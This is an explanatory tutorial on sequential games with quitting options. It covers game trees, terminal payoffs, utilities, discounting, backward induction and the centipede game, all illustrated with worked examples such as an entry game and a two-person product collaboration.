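# How to read and solve sequential games with quitting options: game trees, terminal payoffs and backward induction

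## What a game tree shows

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In many of these situations, the parties take turns and one of them can end the interaction by leaving, such as when a bidder drops out or one side walks away from a negotiation. A game tree is a diagram of such a situation. It shows every possible order of moves, who chooses at each point, and what each player receives at each possible end. Game theorists also call it the extensive form. The glossary of *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the extensive form as a complete account that also includes what the players know at each stage and the probabilities of any chance events.

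In everyday English, "game" can mean either chess itself or a single contest of chess. Kuhn (2003), in *Lectures on the Theory of Games*, uses "game" only for what the rules define and calls a single contest under those rules a "play". Chess is therefore one game, and two people may complete five plays of it in an evening. A tree is a drawing of the game, and each play is a single route through it.

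### Reading a small tree

A firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. A second firm, the challenger, is thinking of coming in. If the challenger stays out, nothing further happens. If it enters, the incumbent either fights it with a price war or cooperates and shares the market. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, attach these payoffs to the story:

```
Challenger ── In ──> Incumbent ── Cooperate ──> (2, 2)
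│                    │
Out                  Fight
│                    │
(1, 5)               (0, 0)
```

The game starts at the left of the tree, where the word "Challenger" marks a decision node, a point where one player chooses. The two lines leaving it are that player's options. The line marked Out leads to a terminal node, where the game ends. The line marked In leads to a second decision node, where the incumbent chooses. Both of the incumbent's options end the game, so the tree has two decision nodes and three terminal nodes.

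Each terminal node lists two payoffs, the challenger's first. A payoff measures how good that outcome is for the player, counting everything the player cares about, and higher numbers are better. The challenger most prefers to enter and meet cooperation (2), then to stay out (1), and least prefers to enter and meet a price war (0). The incumbent would most like the challenger to stay out (5), and it prefers sharing the market (2) to a price war (0).

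Authors lay out this tree in different ways, which can confuse a reader who moves between books. The lecture notes *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* put the incumbent's payoff first, so staying out reads (5, 1). Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes the same situation with payoffs of (1, 2) for staying out, (2, 1) for cooperation and (0, 0) for a fight, with the challenger's payoff first, as in the tree above. His numbers differ from the ones above, but each firm ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

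### The formal parts

The picture corresponds to a short mathematical definition. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, builds a finite game with *n* players out of four parts:

1. A tree with one special node, the origin, where the game starts. One node follows another if the path to it from the origin runs through the other. A terminal node is a node that nothing follows.
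2. A division of all the other nodes into sets numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., *n*. At a node in set 1 the first player chooses, at a node in set 2 the second player chooses, and so on. At a node in set 0 nobody chooses and chance decides.
3. For each chance node, a probability for every branch that leaves it.
4. For each terminal node, a list of *n* numbers, one payoff for each player.

In the entry game *n* is 2. Set 1 holds the origin, set 2 holds the incumbent's node, and set 0 is empty, so the third part does not apply. It would apply if the challenger needed a licence that the authorities grant with probability 0.9. The branch In would then lead to a chance node, with a branch of probability 0.9 to the incumbent's node and a branch of probability 0.1 to a fourth terminal node with its own pair of payoffs. Chance receives no payoff. Once a tree contains chance nodes, though, the players' payoffs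 must do more than rank the terminal nodes. Rosenthal takes them to be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers scaled so that a gamble's worth to a player is the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs.

Osborne defines the same object differently, starting from sequences of actions, which he calls histories, and assigning a player to each history that is not yet complete. The entry game has five histories: the empty history, where every play begins, then (Out), (In), (In, Fight) and (In, Cooperate). Each corresponds to one node of the drawing. Osborne places only one restriction on the list of complete histories: none of them may be the beginning of another. If Out ends the game, no other history can start with Out. This is a useful check on a tree drawn by hand, because if a branch ends the game at one point and continues at another, the drawing has combined two different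 actions.

### What the players know

The entry game is a game of perfect information, which means that players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move. When the incumbent has to choose, it knows that the challenger has entered. As Rosenthal states the condition, a player about to choose knows which node the game has reached, which rules out secret and simultaneous moves. Osborne's parlour-game examples are chess, tic-tac-toe and go. Poker is not a game of perfect information because the players hold hidden cards.

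Suppose instead that the incumbent had to set its price before learning whether the challenger had entered. The tree would then need an incumbent's node after Out as well as after In, and a mark showing that the incumbent could not tell the two apart. Together, the two nodes would form an information set. MathWorld's *Extensive-Form Game* defines this as a set of nodes that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart and where that player has the same options. With perfect information, every information set contains a single node, so the sets can be ignored.

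Complete information is a separate assumption from perfect information. It means that all the players know the rules and everyone's payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on without end. A chess player sees every move and so has perfect information, but lacks complete information if they don't know whether their opponent would be happy with a draw.

### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice at every node where the player might have to move, including nodes that the plan itself rules out. In the entry game, each firm has one node with two options, so each has two strategies. The incumbent has a strategy even if the challenger stays out and the incumbent never moves.

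Together, the players' strategies determine how the whole game is played. The path of play is the sequence of moves made when all players follow their strategies, and it runs from the origin to a single terminal node.

| Challenger's strategy | Incumbent's strategy | Path of play | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | Fight | In, Fight | 0, 0 |
| In | Cooperate | In, Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Out | Fight | Out | 1, 5 |
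| Out | Cooperate | Out | 1, 5 |

The four pairs of strategies produce only three paths. The last two rows differ in what the incumbent would have done, so an observer who saw only the play could not tell them apart.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Two of the four pairs are Nash equilibria. The bottom row of the table is not, because the challenger receives 1 there and would receive 2 by switching to In while the incumbent kept to Cooperate.

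The Nash test applies only from the start of the game. To test play at later nodes, game theorists use subgames. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at one node, contains everything that follows it, and can be played as a game by itself. Under perfect information, every decision node starts a subgame, and the whole game counts as one, so the entry game has two. The smaller one begins after In. Only the incumbent moves in it, and its two ends have payoffs (0, 0) and (2, 2).

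A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Since the whole game is itself a subgame, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect. In the entry game, subgame perfection also requires the incumbent's choice to be its best one at its own node, even if the challenger stays out and play never reaches that node.

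The stricter test requires the game tree. A two-by-two grid, with the challenger's strategies as rows and the incumbent's as columns, is enough to find the Nash equilibria of the entry game. Osborne and Rubinstein begin with such a grid and note that it suits a situation where the incumbent decides at the outset and cannot reconsider after the challenger enters. The grid does not show who moves first, or that the incumbent chooses only after entry, so it has no subgames to examine.

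### Where the representation comes from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the extensive form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they defined a game using sets and partitions and illustrated it with a graph. Harold Kuhn's *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) defined a game as a tree, and this became the standard definition. By 1972, Shapley and Shubik's *Game Theory in Economics* listed "Kuhn trees" among the ordinary concepts of the field. Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to exclude equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of the tree that play never reaches. He first called it perfect equilibrium, but in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he decided that the word "perfect" had been premature, gave it to a stricter concept and renamed the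 old one "subgame perfect". The payoffs of the entry game come from Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), in which a chain with branches in 20 towns faces one possible competitor in each town, one after another. Selten warned readers not to treat the story as a model of a real situation.

### The shape of a quitting game

The challenger's option to stay out is a quitting option, a move that ends the game at once with stated payoffs. In a quitting game, the player at each move chooses between quitting and continuing. The tree is a single line of decision nodes, each with an exit. By convention, the line runs left to right and the exits point down.

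In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, two players alternate, with three turns each. At each turn, the player can stop the game (S) or continue (C). Continuing costs that player 1 dollar and gives the other player 2 dollars. Both start from zero.

```
1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> (3, 3)
│          │          │          │          │          │
S          S          S          S          S          S
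│          │          │          │          │          │
(0, 0)     (−1, 2)    (1, 1)     (0, 3)     (2, 2)     (1, 4)
```

The numbers on the line show whose turn it is, and player 1's payoff comes first in each pair. You can check an entry by following the line up to it. If player 1 continues, player 1 loses 1 dollar and player 2 gains 2, so stopping at the second node yields (−1, 2). If player 2 also continues, player 2's payoff falls to 1 and player 1's rises from −1 to 1, so stopping at the third node yields (1, 1). This is a centipede game, a quitting game in which the total payoff usually grows with each continuation, but each player prefers quitting now to having the other quit next. It is called that because the drawing looks like a long body with many legs.

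A quitting tree with *T* moves in all has *T* + 1 terminal nodes, one for each exit and one at the far right for the play in which nobody quits. Six moves therefore produce seven ends. (Osborne and Rubinstein use *T* for the number of turns each player has, so their count of ends should be 2*T* + 1. The *T* + 1 printed in their text is a slip, which is clear from their own list of the ends.) The entry game fits the pattern with *T* = 2. Calling the incumbent's two options Fight and Cooperate doesn't change the tree's shape, because both options at the last node of any quitting tree end the game.

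A full two-choice tree, in which the game continues after either option until all *T* moves are made, grows much faster. Each move doubles the number of ends, so the tree has 2 to the power *T* ends. In the example in *Game Trees*, two players each make two two-way choices, which gives four moves and 16 ends.

| Moves (*T*) | Ends of a quitting tree (*T* + 1) | Ends of a full two-choice tree (2 to the power *T*) |
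|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

A quitting game with T moves has T decision nodes, while a full tree of the same length has 2^T − 1. A quitting game of 20 moves therefore fits on one sheet of paper, with every decision visible. Its subgames are also easy to find. Any decision node after the first, together with everything that follows it, forms a shorter quitting game.

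Even a small tree can allow many strategies. In the six-move game, player 1 has three decision nodes and so has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. One of them is to stop at the first node and continue at the second and third, although stopping at the first means the game never reaches the other two. Osborne and Rubinstein note that, in everyday terms, player 1 has only four plans: stop at the first, second or third opportunity, or never stop. Player 2 also has eight strategies, and the 64 possible pairs lead to only seven different ends.

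These counts all require a finite horizon, a fixed upper limit on the number of moves. Kuhn observes that parlour games have one because a "stop rule" bounds the length of every play. Tic-tac-toe has a limit of nine moves, one for each square, while chess needs rules against endless repetition. Without such a limit, the line of decision nodes has no last move.

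## Drawing the tree and setting the payoffs

Ann has an idea for a product, and Bob can turn a design into a working prototype. Ann can drop the idea, or spend 2 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars) on a design and show it to Bob. Bob learns something from the design that is worth 1 to him in his other work, whatever happens next. He can then leave, or spend 2 of his own money on building a prototype, which Ann will own. If he builds it, Ann can sell the prototype to another company for 3 and end the collaboration, or launch the product. A launch brings in 10, of which Ann receives 6 and Bob 4.

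To draw the tree for a story like this, work in the following order:

1. List everyone whose choices affect the result. Here that means Ann and Bob. The company that buys prototypes is not a player as long as it simply pays 3. If it could bargain over the price, it would need decision nodes of its own. Uncertain events that nobody controls go to chance nodes.
2. Put the choices in order, and note what each person knows when choosing. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. Bob sees the design before he decides and Ann sees the prototype before she does, so the game has perfect information.
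3. At each decision node, ask whether the player could leave at that point. If so, draw an exit. Ann's second exit includes the sale of the prototype.
4. Decide what ends the game if nobody quits. Here it is the launch. In the six-move centipede game, the rules give each player three turns and then stop play. Many real negotiations have no such limit, and a modeller who invents one gives the players a last move that they do not actually have. This matters because the solution method starts from the last move.
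5. Write one payoff for each player at every terminal node, and nowhere else.

The result is a quitting tree with three moves and four ends, with Ann's payoff first:

```
Ann ── Spend 2 ──> Bob ── Spend 2 ──> Ann ── Launch ──> (4, 3)
│                  │                  │
Quit               Quit               Sell and quit
│                  │                  │
(0, 0)             (−2, 1)            (1, −1)
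```

A real collaboration would have more possible moves, such as Bob copying the design or Ann looking for a second engineer. In a discussion of auction models, Myerson (1992) suggests that a sequence of simple models, each showing the effect of one or two factors, may be better than one complicated model with all of them.

### Adding up the payoffs

Each payoff is the sum of everything the player has gained and lost on the way to that end.

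| End | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann quits at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Bob quits | −2 | 1 |
| Ann sells the prototype | −2 + 3 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Launch | −2 + 6 = 4 | 1 − 2 + 4 = 3 |

Bob's gain of 1 appears at all three later ends because he keeps what he has learned even if the product reaches the market. With these payoffs, both players continue to the launch, as the next section shows.

The gains and losses along a path can always be combined into a payoff at its end. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, points out that exactly one path leads to each end of a tree, so knowing the end is enough to know everything that happened before it. The payoffs in Osborne and Rubinstein's centipede game are running totals of gains and losses.

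### Costs already paid

At her second node, Ann compares a payoff of 1 from selling with 4 from launching. Both payoffs are net of the 2 she spent on the design. Without that cost she would be comparing 3 with 6, and launching would still be better by 3. She has spent that money whichever she chooses, so it does not affect her choice.

The design cost does count at Ann's first node, because she can still avoid it by quitting. If the design cost 7 instead of 2, her payoffs at the three later ends would fall to −7, −4 and −1. If she reached her second node, she would still launch, since losing 1 is better than losing 4. But at the start, every end that follows the design is worse for her than the 0 she gets by quitting, so she should quit. A modeller who leaves the design cost out of the payoffs will predict Ann's last choice correctly but may get her first one wrong.

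This difference determines the whole result in Osborne's holdup game. Person 2 first chooses how hard to work, which fixes the size of a pie. Person 1 then offers person 2 a share *x* of it. If person 2 refuses, neither gets any pie. Osborne subtracts the cost of person 2's effort, *E*, at every end, so accepting gives person 2 *x* − *E* and refusing gives −*E*. Since *E* is subtracted either way, person 2 does best to accept any positive share, however hard the work was. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, person 1 offers nothing and person 2 accepts. Person 2 therefore chooses the less costly of the two effort levels, even if slightly more effort would produce a far larger pie.

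### What the numbers measure

Ann and Bob's tree has no chance nodes, so if each player is also certain of what the other will do, only the order of each player's payoffs matters. Ann's payoffs of 4, 1, 0 and −2 could become 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 5, 4 and −50, and she would make the same choice at each node. *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) calls such payoffs ordinal and uses them throughout the first part of the book.

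Ranking the outcomes is not enough once a player has to weigh probabilities. Suppose a launch pays Ann 12 or nothing, with equal probability, instead of a certain 6. After subtracting the design cost, she ends with 10 or −2. The average is still 4, but some people would take a certain 1 over an even chance of losing 2. We can't tell which Ann would choose just from knowing that she ranks 10 above 1 and 1 above −2.

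To find the utility of Ann's middle outcome, Bonanno assigns a utility of 1 to her best outcome and 0 to her worst. Ann is then offered a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise, and asked what value of *p* would make her indifferent between the gamble and getting the middle outcome for certain. That value is the utility of the middle outcome.

If Ann says 0.25, she is risk neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average amount of money: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1. The launch has an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than 0.25, so she launches. If she says 0.6, she sells, although the launch would bring her four times as much money on average. Quitting at the start leaves her with 0, and asking her the same question about that amount gives its utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such utilities exist for anyone whose preferences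 over gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions. One of them is that, between gambles that can end only in the best or the worst outcome, the person always prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.

Uncertainty about another player has the same effect as a chance node. If Ann thinks that Bob will quit with probability 0.3, she faces a gamble, and the ranking of her payoffs may not be enough to determine whether she should spend the 2.

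Utilities of this kind have no natural zero or unit. We can multiply all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing that player's choices. If *a* is positive, the expected value of *aU* + *b* is *a* times the expected value of *U*, plus *b*, so the option with the higher expected utility stays the same. For example, we could state Bob's payoffs in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, or add a 500-dollar grant that he receives whatever happens, without changing Ann's payoffs.

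Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves a converse for games in which players choose simultaneously and may randomise. If a rule converts each payoff without reference to the rest of the game, and preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, it must multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. The constant may depend on what the other players do, since the player cannot influence that.

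Because we can rescale each player's payoffs separately, we can compare payoffs between players only if they share a unit. We can't conclude from Ann's 4 and Bob's 3 at the launch that Ann is happier with it. The same applies to totals, which are 0, −1, 0 and 7 at the ends of their tree, from left to right. If we multiply Bob's payoffs by 10, the totals become 0, 8, −9 and 34, and Bob's quitting changes from a joint loss to a joint gain although nobody's choices have changed. The growing total in the definition of a centipede game therefore makes sense only for payoffs in a common unit, such as money.

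### When money is not the payoff

So far, the example has assumed that Ann and Bob care only about their own money. Bonanno says that assuming this without checking is a common mistake, which game theorists sometimes make too. He distinguishes a *game-frame*, a tree with outcomes such as sums of money at its ends, from a *game*, which also includes each player's ranking of those outcomes.

In his example, Amy and Beth are dissolving a partnership worth 100,000 dollars. Amy, the senior partner, can offer an even split or propose 70,000 for herself and 30,000 for Beth. If Beth rejects the offer, they go to court, which awards Amy 60 per cent and costs each of them 20,000 in fees. Amy ends up with 40,000 and Beth with 20,000. If Beth cares only about money, she accepts 30,000, and Amy should propose the uneven split. But Beth may think the uneven split so unfair that she would give up 10,000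 to deny it to Amy. In that case Amy should offer an even split, even though the sums of money are the same.

We can measure Beth's sense of fairness with a formula from one of Osborne's exercises. A player's payoff is their own money minus β times the gap between the two players' money, where β measures how much they dislike inequality. With money in thousands of dollars, Beth's payoff is 30 − 40β if she accepts the uneven split and 20 − 20β if she goes to court, so she refuses the split if β is greater than 0.5. At β = 0.6, for example, her payoff is 6 from accepting and 8 from going to court.

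A formula like this still assumes that only the final amounts matter. Weibull notes that people may also care about how they got the money, and may refuse stolen money. A tree can represent this by giving different payoffs to two ends with identical sums.

The same tree of money payments can therefore represent many games, depending on how the players rank its ends. Weibull considers a tree in which one player offers the other either half or a tenth of a sum, and the second player can refuse only the smaller offer. Each player can rank the three ends in six ways without ties, so the tree corresponds to 36 different games.

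To know which game people are playing, a modeller has to know their payoffs. The game theorist Ken Binmore defines payoffs by choices: an outcome has the higher payoff because the player would choose it. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that choices in a game cannot define the payoffs of that same game, because players never get to choose among all its outcomes. Ann and Bob's tree supports his objection. If Ann launches, we learn that she prefers launching to selling. But she never chooses directly between selling the prototype and having Bob quit, so her moves cannot show how she ranks those two outcomes. That information has to come from outside the game. Healy, in *Epistemic Experiments*, elicits players' utilities instead of assuming that they match the money.

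Delay is another reason why a payoff can differ from a sum of money. The usual method is to choose a discount factor δ, the value today of 1 received a year from now, and to multiply an amount that arrives after *t* years by δ to the power *t*. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that Ann pays for the design today. Bob sees it and decides after one year, and the sale or launch pays out after two. The payoffs become:

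| End | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann quits at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Bob quits | −2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Ann sells the prototype | −2 + 0.81 × 3 = 0.43 | 0.9 × (1 − 2) = −0.9 |
| Launch | −2 + 0.81 × 6 = 2.86 | 0.9 × (1 − 2) + 0.81 × 4 = 2.34 |

Each amount has to be discounted from its own date. Multiplying Ann's original 4 by 0.81 gives 3.24, which is too high because it also discounts the 2 she pays today. Discounting does not change the ranking of the ends here, but it could if the wait were longer. If a launch paid nothing until year nine, it would be worth only 0.32 to Ann, and she would do better to sell.

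With a constant δ, Ann ranks the ends the same way whether we measure values from today or from the date of her last choice, because changing the date multiplies all her payoffs by the same number. But someone who discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future may prefer the launch when the project starts and the quick sale when the time comes to choose. One number per end cannot describe both rankings, so modellers often treat the person at each date as a separate player.

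### Mistakes that show in the drawing

A pair of numbers beside a decision node is a warning sign that a payoff may be miscounted. For example, someone may have written −2 next to Ann's first move to record the design cost, and then entered 3 and 6 at her last two ends. If those final payoffs leave out the cost, anyone who solves the tree from its ends will miss it. If they already include it, a reader may subtract it again.

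Software can make this harder to notice. According to Gambit's *Extensive games*, a manual page for a program that builds and analyses games, users can attach payoffs to any node, terminal or not, and a node without an entry counts as zero for every player. If you forget the payoffs where Bob quits, the program will treat that end as (0, 0), which leaves out the cost of Ann's design. Gambit's *User guide* enters (0, 0) for a buyer who opts out of a deal, even though the program would assume it, because an explicit entry makes the tree easier to read.

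A decision node with only one branch suggests a forgotten exit. If we left out Bob's option to quit, his node would lead only to the prototype, and he would have no decision to make. Counting the ends also helps, since a quitting tree with three moves should have four. Neither check will reveal a third option missing from a node with two branches. For instance, Ann could abandon the prototype without selling it, for payoffs of (−2, −1). Leaving this out does no harm while she can sell for 3, because selling is always better for her. If the buyer disappeared, she would have to abandon the prototype to quit.

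A payoff of 0 for quitting is worth checking, because a player who quits can usually do something else. In Bonanno's version of the entry game, the challenger's payoff for staying out is 1, representing the million dollars it would earn from another investment. If sharing the market paid only half a million, entering would be a mistake, but it would look profitable if the payoff for staying out were set to 0.

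The same applies to Ann. If she could earn 5 from other work by dropping the idea at once, her first exit should be (5, 0), and even a successful launch would not be worth her time. The other work may lose value as she waits. If it would still pay 3 after Bob quit, her payoff at that end would be −2 + 3 = 1. Some modellers subtract the lost 5 from the ends where she gives it up instead of adding it to the exit. Either method works, but using both counts the 5 twice.

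Concern for others can also be counted twice. If Beth's β is 0.3, accepting the uneven split is worth 18 to her and going to court is worth 14, so she accepts. Her dislike of the inequality has already reduced the value of accepting from 30 to 18, so a critic who says she will refuse because the offer is unfair is counting that dislike again. If the critic knows Beth better than the modeller does, then β is too low, and the remedy is to correct the payoffs and solve the tree again. Lehtinen separates *modelling* a game, when every motive goes into the payoffs, from *analysing* it, when the payoffs stay fixed.

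Some theorists doubt that payoffs can represent every motive. Team reasoning is the idea that people sometimes ask what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* reports that its advocates think changing the payoffs cannot explain how people coordinate on an outcome that is best for everyone. If they are right, the model has to change how players choose, because adjusting the terminal payoffs cannot capture this kind of reasoning.

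## Solving the tree from its last moves

Backward induction starts with the last choices in the tree, which a player can make without predicting what anyone else will do, and works back to the first. Whether Ann should pay for a design depends on what Bob will do with it, and Bob's choice depends on what Ann will do with his prototype. Ann's last choice depends only on her own payoffs. She gets 4 from launching and 1 from selling, so she launches.

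Because Ann will launch, building the prototype leads to (4, 3). Bob gets 3 from building and 1 from quitting, so he builds. At the start, Ann therefore gets 4 from spending 2 on the design and 0 from quitting. She spends the money, nobody quits, and the result is (4, 3).

### The procedure

Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, write backward induction as a loop that works on any finite tree with perfect information and no chance nodes:

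1. Find a decision node whose options all end the game.
2. Pick the option with the highest payoff for the player who moves there, and record it.
3. Write the payoffs from that end, for all the players, beside the node.
4. Erase the branches that leave the node, so that it becomes a terminal node of a smaller tree.
5. Repeat until only the origin remains.

The loop records a choice for every decision node, so these choices give each player a complete strategy. The payoffs beside the origin are the result of the game.

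Step 3 copies every player's payoff, not just that of the player who chose. Bob's 3 doesn't affect Ann's decision to launch, but we need it one move earlier, when Bob chooses. Writing the copied payoffs in a different colour helps show that they are working notes, not payments the players collect along the way.

For a quitting game, the loop reduces to a short recursion. The decision nodes are numbered from 1 to *T*. Let *e*(*k*) be the payoffs if a player quits at node *k*, and let *e*(*T* + 1) be the payoffs if nobody quits. The value of node *k*, written *V*(*k*), lists the payoffs the players will receive if the game reaches that node.

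```
V(T+1) = e(T+1)
V(k)   = e(k)     if the player at node k gets more from e(k) than from V(k+1)
V(k)   = V(k+1)   if the player at node k gets more from V(k+1) than from e(k)
```

The continuation value for the player at node *k* is that player's payoff in *V*(*k* + 1). At Bob's node, for example, it is 3. If the player's exit payoff equals the continuation value, there is a tie, and we have to follow both branches.

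The loop deals with each node once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes. A quitting game of 20 moves takes 20 comparisons. Solving the same game from a grid of strategies would be far slower, because each player has ten decision nodes and so 1,024 strategies, and the grid has more than a million cells. *The gtree Package*, a textbook chapter on solving trees in the programming language R, reports times for randomly generated games. A tree with 2,187 ends took 22 milliseconds, and one with three times as many took 67.

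### How a better exit can hurt its holder

Suppose the buyer offers Ann 7 for the prototype instead of 3. Selling then gives her −2 + 7 = 5, so the payoffs at her last exit become (5, −1). The rest of the tree stays the same.

| Decision | If the sale brings 3 | If the sale brings 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, with the prototype | Launches (4 against 1), value (4, 3) | Sells (5 against 4), value (5, −1) |
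| Bob, with the design | Builds (3 against 1), value (4, 3) | Quits (1 against −1), value (−2, 1) |
| Ann, at the start | Spends 2 (4 against 0), value (4, 3) | Quits (0 against −2), value (0, 0) |

The better offer lowers Ann's payoff by 4 and Bob's by 3, even though she never gets to sell anything. Ann would sell a finished prototype, so Bob would not pay for one and would leave with what he learned from the design. Ann would then have spent 2 for nothing, so she drops the idea at once.

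An exit fee can solve the problem. Suppose that, before the game starts, Ann signs a binding contract to pay a fee if she sells the prototype. Selling would then give her 5 minus the fee, which is less than 4 if the fee is greater than 1. She would launch instead, so Bob builds, and the result is (4, 3) again. Ann never pays the fee, so it doesn't matter who would receive it. A fee of 0.5 would not help, because she would still get 4.5 from selling.

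Osborne sets a military version of this problem as an exercise. Army 2 occupies an island, and army 1 decides whether to attack. If it does, army 2 can fight or retreat over a bridge to its mainland. Both armies most want to hold the island and least want a fight, so we can give holding it a payoff of 2, not holding it 1, and a fight 0. Army 2 would retreat from an attack, since 1 is better than 0, so army 1 attacks and takes the island. If army 2 burns the bridge beforehand, an attack can only lead to a fight, so army 1 doesn't attack and army 2 keeps the island. Osborne traces the idea to Sun-tzu, who advised attackers to leave a surrounded enemy a way out.

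An extra exit hurts Ann and army 2 because another player moves first and can foresee that they will use it. It could never hurt someone playing alone, who could ignore it.

### Why there is always a solution

Pure strategies are strategies that never randomise. If a game is finite and has perfect information, the players can always reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium using only pure strategies. Etessami proves this in *Games of Perfect Information* by working up from short games to long ones, as backward induction does.

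The argument is by induction on the largest number of moves a game can last. A game with no moves is already solved. Now we assume that every game of at most *k* moves has a solution and consider a game that can last *k* + 1 moves. Each option at its first node leads to a smaller game that we can already solve, and the solution of the whole game includes the solutions of all these smaller games. If a player moves first, that player chooses the option whose smaller game gives them the most. There are finitely many options, so at least one is best. If chance moves first, each player's expected payoff is the probability-weighted average of their payoffs in the smaller games.

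No player can gain by departing from the resulting strategies. Players other than the first mover choose only inside the smaller games, where they already have no better choice. The first mover also has no better choice inside any smaller game and has picked the best one to enter, so the longer game has a solution too. Repeating the argument shows that games of any finite length have a solution.

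The theorem can fail for games that are not finite. Osborne gives the example of a single player who names any number less than 1 and receives that amount. There is no largest number below 1, so the player could always have done better by naming a slightly higher one.

Backward induction can also fail without perfect information. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If they show their coins simultaneously, then for every pair of pure strategies, the loser would have won by switching. If the second player sees the first coin before choosing, backward induction works, and the second player always wins.

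Osborne credits the existence theorem to Kuhn's 1953 paper. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) already calls it Kuhn's theorem. Many textbooks instead credit the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. For instance, Slantchev's *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games* (2008) describes Zermelo as reasoning back from the last decisions in a game. Schwalbe and Walker translated Zermelo's paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found no backward induction in it.

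Zermelo considered games like chess, with two opposed players, no chance moves and finitely many positions. He allowed play to go on forever and counted an endless game as a draw, so his games need not have a last move to work backward from. He gave exact conditions under which White can force a win, or can at least avoid losing. It follows that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. He did not determine which of these is true.

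Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win takes. He argued that a forced win never needs more moves than there are positions, because a longer game would repeat a position, and White could have played the winning continuation the first time. Dénes Kőnig objected in 1927 that Black might not play the same way both times. László Kalmár soon filled the gap, also without backward induction. The earliest proof by backward induction that Schwalbe and Walker found is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book.

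### The centipede game

The procedure gives a surprising result in the centipede game. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used this version, with payoffs in dollars:

```
1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> (256, 64)
│          │          │          │          │          │
S          S          S          S          S          S
│          │          │          │          │          │
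(4, 1)     (2, 8)     (16, 4)    (8, 32)    (64, 16)   (32, 128)
```

We start at the sixth node, where player 2 gets 128 from stopping and 64 from continuing.

| Node | Player | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from continuing | Choice | Value of the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 128 | 64 | Stop | (32, 128) |
| 5 | 1 | 64 | 32 | Stop | (64, 16) |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 | Stop | (8, 32) |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 8 | Stop | (16, 4) |
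| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | Stop | (2, 8) |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Stop | (4, 1) |

Both players would stop at each of their nodes, so the game ends at the first move with 4 dollars for player 1 and 1 dollar for player 2. Their total is 5 dollars, compared with 320 at the last end of the tree. Both would have done better at any end from the third onwards. Game theorists accept the six comparisons but disagree about whether rational players must stop at once.

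Two properties of the payoffs produce this result, and together they define the centipede game more exactly:

- The last player to move gets more from stopping than from letting the game reach its far end.
- At every earlier node, the player who moves gets more from stopping than from having the other player stop at the next node.

By the first property, the last player stops. The player before knows that continuing would lead to that exit, and by the second property does better by stopping now. The same reasoning applies at each node back to the first. Payoffs further along the tree never enter the comparison. If the final payoffs changed from (256, 64) to (1,000,000, 127), player 1 would still stop at the first node, because player 2 would still prefer 128 to 127 at the last node.

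*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a class of centipede games in which the total payoff stays at 2 and only its division between the players changes. It also puts the game from *Checkmate* in a general class where one payoff is always a fixed multiple of the other and each continuation multiplies both by a constant. In the *Checkmate* game, the larger payoff is four times the smaller, and continuing doubles both. A player who stops gets four times the current smaller payoff, but a player who continues gets only twice that smaller payoff if the other stops next. If each continuation multiplied the payoffs by five instead, continuing would be better at every node.

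We can see the same change more easily in what Hu and colleagues call linear games. Stopping gives the player who moves 1 more than the other player, and continuing raises both payoffs by a fixed amount *c*. Two six-move examples are:

| *c* | Exits, in order | Far end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1, 0), (0.8, 1.8), (2.6, 1.6), (2.4, 3.4), (4.2, 3.2), (4, 5) | (5.8, 4.8) |
| 1.5 | (1, 0), (1.5, 2.5), (4, 3), (4.5, 5.5), (7, 6), (7.5, 8.5) | (10, 9) |

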